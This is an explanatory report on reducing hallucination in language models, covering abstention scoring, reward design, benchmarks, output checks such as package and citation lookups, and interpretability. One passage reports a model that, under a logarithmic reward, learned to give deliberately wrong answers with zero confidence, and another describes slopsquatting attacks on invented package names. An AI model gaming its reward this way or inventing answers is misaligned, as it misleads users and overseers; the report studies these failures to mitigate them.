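All four models did better when told the rule, and they declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. A model can decline more often without following the threshold, a distinction that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws for open models. The four models tested here date from 2025, and newer ones may follow a stated threshold more closely.

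### Why pretraining produces guesses

Scoring helps to explain why guessing survives the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues also offer a statistical explanation of how it starts in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their argument holds even if the training text contains no errors. In outline:

1. Mix valid statements from the training data with an equal number of random false ones, and ask a classifier to tell them apart.
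2. Any language model can do this job. Software accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements.
3. If the classifier wrongly accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a fairly high probability, and will therefore sometimes generate it.

Working this out gives a lower limit on the share of the model's output that is false:

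error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. For a language model, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

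A classifier can learn to recognize misspelled words, so the lower limit on the model's error rate is small for spelling. If a birthday is missing from the training data, the classifier can do little better than guess at random. Its error rate is then close to one half, which puts the lower limit for the model close to 1.

Counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the observations in a sample occurred only once, the chance that the next observation will be new is about 20%. So if 20% of the birthday facts in a pretrained model's training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem guarantees slightly less, about 18% minus δ with 100 million training examples.

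This explanation fits invented references less well, since most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is one of two 2024 papers often cited as proof that hallucination can't be eliminated. In it, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result about facts that appear once, assuming that the facts follow no pattern and that the model is calibrated in the sense above. Their model did not respond to questions and could not output "I don't know".

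Xu and colleagues relied on the theory of computation instead. They treated both the model and the truth as computable functions from questions to answers, and counted any output that differs from the truth as a hallucination. They then listed all possible models and defined a truth that differs, on the nth question, from the answers of the first n models. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on infinitely many questions. The proof covers models of any size, but it uses a truth chosen to make them wrong, so it gives no error rate for the questions people ask. It also counts "I don't know" as an error whenever an answer exists.

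Neither result rules out a system that avoids false statements by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The first result does not apply to this system because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, producing "I don't know" much more often than people write it. The proof by Xu and colleagues does apply, but the system's only errors under their definition are refusals. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are not inevitable, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

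The database system is also nearly useless, and other theoretical work suggests that this reflects a general tradeoff. According to Kalai and colleagues, papers by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce much of the valid output. In practice, a system that estimates its confidence imperfectly will also decline some questions it would have answered correctly. Declining more therefore reduces both errors and correct answers, unless the confidence estimates improve.

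In work on declining, "calibration" usually means that a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model can be well calibrated in this sense and still be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. The training methods below aim at calibrated confidence in answers.

### Training a model to decline

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and the same low value for everything else, training favors guessing over declining, which is the flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in tests.

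*TruthRL* (2025) replaces this with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It trains the model with GRPO, which generates several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that one of four responses declines and the other three are wrong. The old reward gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With the new reward, declining scores above the average of −0.75, so training reinforces it. If two responses are right, one is wrong and one declines, the average is +0.25, so declining scores below it and training makes it less likely.

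With these rewards, declining to answer earns more than the group average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. This corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, or a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. A company that needs 90% confidence before its assistant promises a refund would need a different reward or an additional check.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for declining to answer. Across several models and data sets, moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Training on examples of refusals beforehand could also help models decline when they should, if applied carefully. Joren and colleagues' small Mistral model, for example, gave more wrong answers after such training.

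RLCR takes another approach. Damani and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the reward as

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore gains by reporting its confidence accurately. It also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right, since p² rises with p.

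The squared penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty also rewards accurate confidence, but it can grow without limit, so a model may do best by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues compared the two penalties on a toy prediction task:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average squared error of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 34.4% | 0.22 |
| Logarithmic | 0% | 0.00 |

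With the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. This is because an answer with a 34.4% chance of being right earns at best an average reward of about −0.30 under that penalty, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model was almost perfectly calibrated but never right, so good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful.

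RLCR lets the operator decide when the model should decline. The retailer could require a confidence of 0.9 for refund questions and 0.5 for product suggestions without retraining the model. *TruthRL* instead sets the threshold during training.

### Whether reinforcement training discourages declining

Reinforcement learning can train a model to stop declining if the reward treats refusals like errors. In the *TruthRL* experiments, such a reward quickly drove declining to nearly zero, while a three-level reward that scored refusals separately from errors preserved it. OpenAI's data on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, suggest a similar effect. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning.

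Neither result settles the matter for current models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and *TruthRL* compares rewards in an experiment, not in training a commercial product. GPT-5-mini declined far more often than the earlier o4-mini, so newer training does not always make models less willing to decline. Current models vary greatly in how often they guess. No published test appears to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning in a current model, and developers seldom disclose the rewards they use. Buyers therefore have to test how a particular model behaves.

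### Choosing a model with AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions that models must answer from memory, without tools. The testing company Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

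The benchmark's index, now called the Net Score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0. The hallucination rate is still the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page shows why a buyer needs more than one of these figures. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting leads on both accuracy, with 79%, and the Net Score, with 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answers wrongly, about 12%. Since 21% of its responses are not correct, its hallucination rate is about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium reasoning, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It isn't among the top three on the Net Score, so its score is at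 most 64 and its accuracy at most about 66%. Fable therefore answers more questions correctly than Gemini, but when it doesn't give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one instead of declining far more often than Gemini does.

The better choice between Fable and Gemini again depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer when a right answer earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0. Per 100 questions, Fable scores 79 − 12c. If Gemini's accuracy is 66%, it scores about 66 − 1.4c and is the better choice when c exceeds 1.2. If its accuracy is only 50%, it scores 50 − 2c and is the better choice when c exceeds 2.9.

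The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable learned the answers to four of every nine questions that it now declines or answers partially, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 71%, even though it made no more errors. Buyers should therefore also check the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly.

Developers' reputations for accuracy and low hallucination go out of date quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version of its benchmark in November 2025, it reported that Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Anthropic now leads on accuracy, and the three models with the lowest hallucination rates are two Gemini models and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Scores from the two versions are not comparable because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy,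 but the change in ranking is still informative.

General ability is also a poor guide. In the paper on the original version, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on tests of overall capability but poorly on the index because they often guessed. The older Llama 3.1 405B did better on the index than several more capable models.

Overall rankings now give some credit for declining to answer. In Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score and the hallucination rate for 5%. This partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint that leaderboards ignore such measures, but most of the index still consists of tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

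For a system with retrieval, the retailer should use AA-Omniscience only to shortlist models, then test them on its own questions with the relevant pages removed. It needs to know how often a model invents an answer when the search has missed the evidence, and retrieved text seems to make models less willing to decline.

### Refusing too often

If declining is the correct response to every question in a test, the test can't show whether a model also declines questions it could answer correctly. This was true of one 100-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026).

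A second test in the same paper had 50 questions, including some that the models should have answered. Telling the models to decline when the evidence was inadequate eliminated wrong answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. That figure is very uncertain, and both models are old. The 10% represents at most two questions, because a combined method that declined the same ones still got at least 96% of all 50 responses right.

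A better check is to ask the declined questions again and tell the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5-mini. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, the model declined only 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were correct. GPT-5-mini had therefore been right to decline most of these questions, unless a wrong answer does almost no harm.

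If the retailer tries this and finds that 95% of the forced guesses are right, its assistant probably declines too often. The retailer should check the results for each type of question separately, since an assistant can decline too often on opening hours and too rarely on refunds.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what an error and a refusal cost. Let e be the cost of a wrong answer and r the cost of declining, both measured against a right answer. Answering costs (1 − p)e on average, so it is cheaper than declining if

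p > 1 − r/e.

Suppose the retailer pays €4 for an employee to handle each declined question and loses €40 on average from a wrong answer about returns. The threshold is then 1 − 4/40, or 90%. For a question about opening hours, where an error might cost €5, the threshold is 20%. If declining costs at least as much as an error, the assistant should always answer. The formula agrees with the scoring rule above, because the penalty L equals e/r − 1, which is 9 in the returns example.

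A lower cost of declining justifies a higher threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can also express uncertainty by leaving out a detail or asking a question. If linking to the returns page instead of calling an employee reduces the cost of declining to €1, the threshold for questions about returns rises to 97.5%.

The formula needs the real probability that an answer is right, and a model's stated confidence may be too high. Kalai's four models scored below zero at a stated threshold of 75%, so writing "answer only if you are 90% sure" into the prompt is not enough. The retailer should collect a confidence score for each answer, either from the model or from the agreement among repeated samples, and check the scores against graded answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions about returns:

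| Confidence score | Questions | Actually right | Cost of answering | Cost of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 600 | 97% | €720 | €2,400 |
| 85–95% | 200 | 92% | €640 | €800 |
| 70–85% | 120 | 80% | €960 | €480 |
| Below 70% | 80 | 50% | €1,600 | €320 |

Answering costs less than declining only in the top two rows, so the retailer should set the cut-off at a score of 85%. The total cost is then €2,160, compared with €3,920 if the assistant answers everything and €4,000 if it declines everything. Wrong answers fall from 98 to 34, but the assistant also withholds 136 right answers.

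With only 200 graded answers, the second row's true accuracy could be anywhere from 87% to 95%, which is too wide a range to tell whether it is above the break-even point of 90%. The retailer should grade more answers in that row's score range before relying on the cut-off, and repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the search, since any of these can change what a given score means.

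## Checking the output before it is used

Software can check a model's answer before anyone acts on it. Some checks give a definite result, such as whether a software package exists. Others give an estimate, such as a second model's judgment that a page supports a sentence. The definite checks should run first because they take little compute and because there is no need to check whether a source supports a claim if the source doesn't exist.

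### Packages, papers and cases that do not exist

Programmers rely on packages, ready-made code that anyone can publish in a public registry and install with one command. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails. But an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, which programmers may then install. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

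Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked whether the packages named in their answers existed in the registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist when the model wrote the answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer (2.2%), because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach users of all five. Such attacks seem to be rare so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models came out between October 2025 and March 2026. Newer models may do better, and coding agents may too, because they can look up a name before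 they use it.

A program can run this lookup on every answer, but it has to allow for packages that are imported under a different name. For example, Python code imports the package opencv-python as `cv2`, so `import cv2` is correct. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such names as invented. Correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth.

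An existence check also passes a wrong name that somebody has registered. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore added a classifier that checks for signs of a dubious package, such as few maintainers or no link to its source code. In their test of small open models, 90 of 179 flags were for names already on PyPI. That count overstates the danger, since 54 of the 90 were for names such as `PIL` and `skimage`, which are correct in an import statement and wrong only in an install command. A company can avoid having to guess which packages are dubious by letting its software install only those on an approved list.

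References to papers need a fuller check. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models without web search could supply the missing reference in each of 69 biomedical passages. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and only 31.8% were right in every detail. By contrast, the newest models in the Stanford study that Губайловский described hardly ever made up references. The passages may explain some of the difference, since 50 of the 69 had already carried a fabricated reference in print.

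When a reference led to a real paper, it named the right journal 97% of the time but listed the right authors only 52% of the time. The model typically gave the real first author and invented the others. Some responses paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. Software should therefore fetch the record behind the identifier, compare it with the reference, and use the authors and year from the record.

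A failed lookup proves that a source does not exist only if the database is complete. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI agents that look for errors in legal briefs. CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these, while GPT-5, which searched other sources more often, flagged 25.0%.

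A working link is also weak evidence that the linked page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked research reports written by language models with web search. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but a judge model rated only 39% to 77% of the claims as supported by the linked pages. When the researchers raised the number of tool calls allowed from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, though nearly all its links still worked.

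### Quotations and code

Software can check a quotation by searching for it in the source. An exact search rejects a genuine quotation if a line break or quotation mark has changed. It also rejects quotations that join separate passages, which a model often produced for *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law. *GRACE* therefore looks first for identical text, then for text that is identical without its formatting, and finally for each fragment separately, rejecting the quotation if any fragment is missing.

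A quotation that joins separate fragments of a source can mislead even when each fragment is genuine. Suppose a retailer's handbook reads "Customers can return goods within 30 days. This does not apply to opened laptops." The quotation "Customers can return … opened laptops" would pass a check that each fragment appears in the handbook, so quotations with gaps need a further check that they preserve the source's meaning.

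A genuine quotation can also support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and attach a quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 provided genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. In one case, it recommended aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the attached quotation recommended aspirin without giving a starting date. Even the best model, GPT-5 mini, fully supported only 78.3% of its claims.

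Generated code can be checked by running it, in an isolated copy of the system in case it does damage. A compiler or type checker can find many calls to nonexistent functions before the code runs, and tests can find wrong results. The system should take the test results from the test software, not from the agent's report. Code that runs can still be wrong, so the tests should cover the rules it must follow, such as a 14-day return period.

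### Whether the source supports the claim

An entailment checker is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) explains that the source serves as the premise and the language model's output as the hypothesis. The checker estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "Opened laptops have a 14-day return period" entails "You can return an opened laptop on day 10", contradicts "You can return an opened laptop on day 21", and neither entails nor contradicts "Refunds take five days".

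Entailment checkers can be small enough to run on a company's own servers, but their accuracy depends on the task. *MuninAI* (2026) tested one, MiniCheck, on 120 human-labeled responses. MiniCheck's AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.95 for question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 for two other tasks.

Comparing the embeddings of the answer and the source takes less computation, but it measures whether they concern the same subject, not whether the source supports the answer. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) found that GPT-4's hallucinated answers scored higher on such a measure than its sound ones. One hallucinated answer, about cleaning a laptop keyboard, closely followed the wording of the retrieved passages but added something they didn't contain. The data included only about 40 hallucinated answers from GPT-4, an old model, but the weakness comes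 from the method.

One wrong name or number changes the overall meaning of a sentence very little. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each name, number and noun phrase with the evidence. The score for numbers is the count of values that appear in both the answer and the evidence, divided by the count of all values that appear in either. If the only number in the answer is 30 and the only number in the evidence is 14, the score is 0.

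Long answers usually need a claim-by-claim check by a judge model, like the one in HalluHard. The following procedure adapts an algorithm by Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own. "It lasts 14 days" becomes "The return period for opened laptops is 14 days."
2. Find evidence for each claim in the cited source or, if there is none, in a trusted collection.
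3. Discard passages that don't bear on the question.
4. Ask the judge whether the remaining evidence supports every part of the claim, and compare names and numbers separately.
5. If a claim fails, search a wider collection, write a new answer from the evidence found, and check its claims too.
6. If no collection provides support, decline to answer.

The original algorithm returns the model's first answer without a search if the model is confident enough in it. This saves money, but the system also returns wrong answers when the model is confident in them. The full system beat the same small model without search on up to 83.7% of questions in a test set, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking and how much from retrieval. The system still tended to accept false premises in questions.

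The public leaderboard LLM-AggreFact ranks checkers by their balanced accuracy on 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 data sets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so guessing scores 50%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (November 2026) reported 79.5% for their company's system, which combines three models. The best single model did equally well. Accuracy varied widely between data sets. Their system reached 90.6% on one, but it and the other leading systems scored only about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains specialists' questions.

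These scores measure whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A judge can catch claims based on outdated pages if it has a list of replaced documents, but it may miss them if the list is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards. When a replacement was missing from the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1 of 24 outdated citations. It caught 23 when it had only the documents' texts and no list.

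### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy, which needs no source, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the model receives the same question repeatedly. According to Haque and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

The software first samples several answers, then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "14 days" and "two weeks" therefore belong together, although they share no words. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the entropy in bits is

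H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

Suppose the retailer asks ten times how long customers have to return an opened laptop:

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 30 days | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| No returns | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.485 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 if they all differed. The retailer could hold back answers whose entropy is above a threshold it has set using graded examples.

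If the search keeps finding last year's page and the model answers "30 days" all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers, because the formula measures only whether the answers agree. Kim and colleagues' reworded questions often produced consistent errors of this kind. The method can also raise false alarms when a question has many right answers, such as a request for a gift idea. It also takes more computation, since the model has to generate ten answers, which must then be compared.

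### When the model checks itself

In self-critique, the model receives its own draft and looks for mistakes. Chain-of-verification is a more structured version:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It lists questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers each question separately, ideally without seeing the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

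Hiding the draft in step 3 matters because a model may repeat a statement already in its context. The method can correct slips, where a model gets a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked about it directly. If the model has learned the wrong fact, it will probably repeat the error when asked directly, which will appear to confirm the draft.

A different model may make the same mistakes. Raj and Sahu's system passed a request to a larger Llama model when a small one kept producing suspicious package names, but the larger model also failed on about 84% of these requests. They recommend a fallback from another model family but did not test one. Such a fallback wouldn't remove all shared errors, since Churilov's five models came from four developers and still invented 104 names in common. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that models that hallucinate less are also better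 at locating hallucinations, which suggests that writing and checking rely on the same knowledge.

A checking model is much less useful when it makes the same errors as the model that wrote the text. Suppose the writing model produces 50 false claims and the checker misses 20% of them, so 10 pass. If both models make the same error on 25 of those claims, the checker misses all 25 and 20% of the other 25, so 30 pass. A current policy page or a test result can reveal an error that both models share, so giving the checker new evidence is usually better than adding another model that relies only on its training.

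### How many flags are correct

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a detector catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and misses 10. It also flags about 48 of the 950 true claims, so only about 46% of its flags are correct.

In general, if f is the share of claims that are false, the share of flags that are correct is

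Se × f / (Se × f + (1 − Sp) × (1 − f)),

where Se and Sp are the detector's sensitivity and specificity. When f is small, the many true claims produce more flags than the few false ones, even at a low false-alarm rate.

Real detectors differ widely in how they trade missed hallucinations against false alarms. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model GPT-6 Sol with decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. On 2,675 responses with their sources, GPT-6 Sol and two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, all had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%. The table applies their measured error rates to 1,000 items, of which 50 are false.

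| Detector | False items caught | True items flagged | Flags that are correct | False items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 40 | 48 | 46% | 10 |
| Decider | 34 | 30 | 53% | 16 |
| Jev | 40 | 137 | 22% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 274 | 15% | 3 |

In the test itself, about 64% of GPT-6 Sol's flags were correct, because 35% of the responses contained a hallucination. A supplier's figure for correct flags therefore means little unless the supplier also reports what share of the test items were false. The same applies to the legal test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in which about a quarter of the citations were wrong. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but 40.8% of its flags were correct, and that percentage would be lower in a carefully written brief with fewer wrong citations.

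GPT-6 Sol's strictness may suit refund promises, where a missed error is expensive, if the retailer has enough staff to review the flags. The Decider is probably the better choice for product descriptions, and it cost 9 cents for the whole test, compared with $11 for GPT-6 Sol. Hobbs and Hinson point out that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore the checker. Their system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. It passed 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

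### What to do after a flag

The right response depends on which check failed and what an error would cost.

| What the check found | Response |
|---|---|
| A package, case or paper is missing from a complete database | Remove it, along with any claim that rests on it |
| The database may be incomplete | Search another one, then ask a person |
| A quotation doesn't match | Find the correct passage in the source, or remove the quotation |
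| The code fails | Give the agent the error message and a limited number of further attempts |
| The source doesn't support a claim | Search again, and remove the claim if nothing supports it |
| Repeated answers disagree | Retrieve a document that settles the question, or decline to answer |
| A flagged claim promises money or affects someone's safety | Hold the whole answer for a person |

Removing text that fails a check is the simplest response, but it can make the remaining text misleading. If software deletes the second half of "You can return laptops within 30 days, but opened ones only within 14", the customer will think the 30-day limit also applies to opened laptops. The system should check the whole shortened answer before sending it.

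Another search often helps when a claim is sound but comes with too little evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a judge model look for the missing support in the guideline sections that each model had read. For Claude Opus 5, this raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1% without changing the claims.

Asking a model to revise its answer has produced mixed results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models a tool that tests links and let them replace the bad ones. By their main count, broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a separate breakdown classifies 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, and the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of all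 links. GPT-5.1 cited 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main experiment without it, so it may have improved partly by citing fewer links.

Weaker models benefited less from revising. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds. In Raj and Sahu's test, another attempt by the same small model fixed only 28 of 114 flagged answers. Their software raised the temperature each time, which makes the answer more likely to change but not more likely to be correct.

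Neither experiment shows how often revision introduces new errors, because both counted the flagged items that remained but not the correct statements that revision made wrong. Rao and colleagues also did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, so a model could have improved its score by replacing a dead link with a live but irrelevant one.

The risk grows with the number of false alarms, since each one sends a true claim to be rewritten. Suppose rewriting corrects half of the false claims and makes a tenth of the true ones false. With the example detector, rewriting would correct 20 claims and make about 5 false, reducing the errors from 50 to about 35. With a detector as strict as GPT-6 Sol, it would correct about 24 and make 27 false, raising the errors to about 53.

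The retailer can measure both effects by grading a sample of answers before and after revision. It can limit the damage by letting the model change only the flagged claim, running every check again on the revised answer, and stopping after two attempts. If the claim still fails, the assistant should decline to answer or pass the question to an employee, along with the claim and the evidence used to check it.

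## What can be seen inside the model when a mitigation fails

Suppose the retailer's logs show that the current returns page was in the prompt and the assistant still answered "30 days". The team knows the answer was wrong and the search was not at fault, but it doesn't know why the model failed to use the page. People often explain such cases by calling the model a black box, a term that covers three separate problems, each with a different remedy.

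### Three kinds of opacity

A company that rents a model sends and receives text but can't see the weights (the model's parameters) or the activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt). Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that this is a limit on access, not a property of the technology. The developer can read all of these numbers, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

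Researchers can read the weights in a network without knowing what they do. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center trained on small algorithmic tasks. The largest one its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and they had tried hard to understand one with 432 but failed. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is 250 million times the size of the 32-parameter network.

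Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. His working hypothesis is that neurons in an early image model looked like arbitrary mixtures mainly because of ordinary design problems. Even if he is right, someone would still have to explain how a large number of understandable neurons combined to produce "30 days".

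Two leading research teams have moved away from seeking a complete explanation of how models work. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it would concentrate on specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, where a complete explanation has proven difficult and the team now favours work that can help within about 18 months.

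Many models write out reasoning before they answer or explain the answer afterwards. Even a company that only rents access to a model can often read this text. But the model generates it token by token, like any other output, so it can be plausible without matching the computation that produced the answer.

### Why a model answers about something it doesn't know

To find out what activations represent, researchers look for features: directions in the model's internal vectors that correspond to something a person can name, such as "unfamiliar name". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds such directions. It rewrites a token's vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

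x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a feature's direction, each a is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers use a method called steering, in which they add αd to x while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related tool with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of such a person. They traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When they asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for a known person and a known answer suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the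 model answered "Basketball".

When the researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. For a less well-known researcher, Josh Batson, these features were inactive and the model declined without any intervention.

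Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in open models. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. The features that best separated the two groups did so for all four types of name and appeared in the middle layers.

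In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, steering with the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but changing the weights so that the model could no longer express the "unknown" direction greatly reduced them. Later layers normally extract facts from the name's vector. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to the name, which suggests how it blocks recall.

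Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the model's own activation vector, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed strengths well above the features' normal activity. Such strong interventions show that the features can control the answer, but they provide less evidence about how much the features do so in ordinary use.

The pattern appears in several models, but the details differ. Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the smallest model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating the "unknown name" features did not by itself make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

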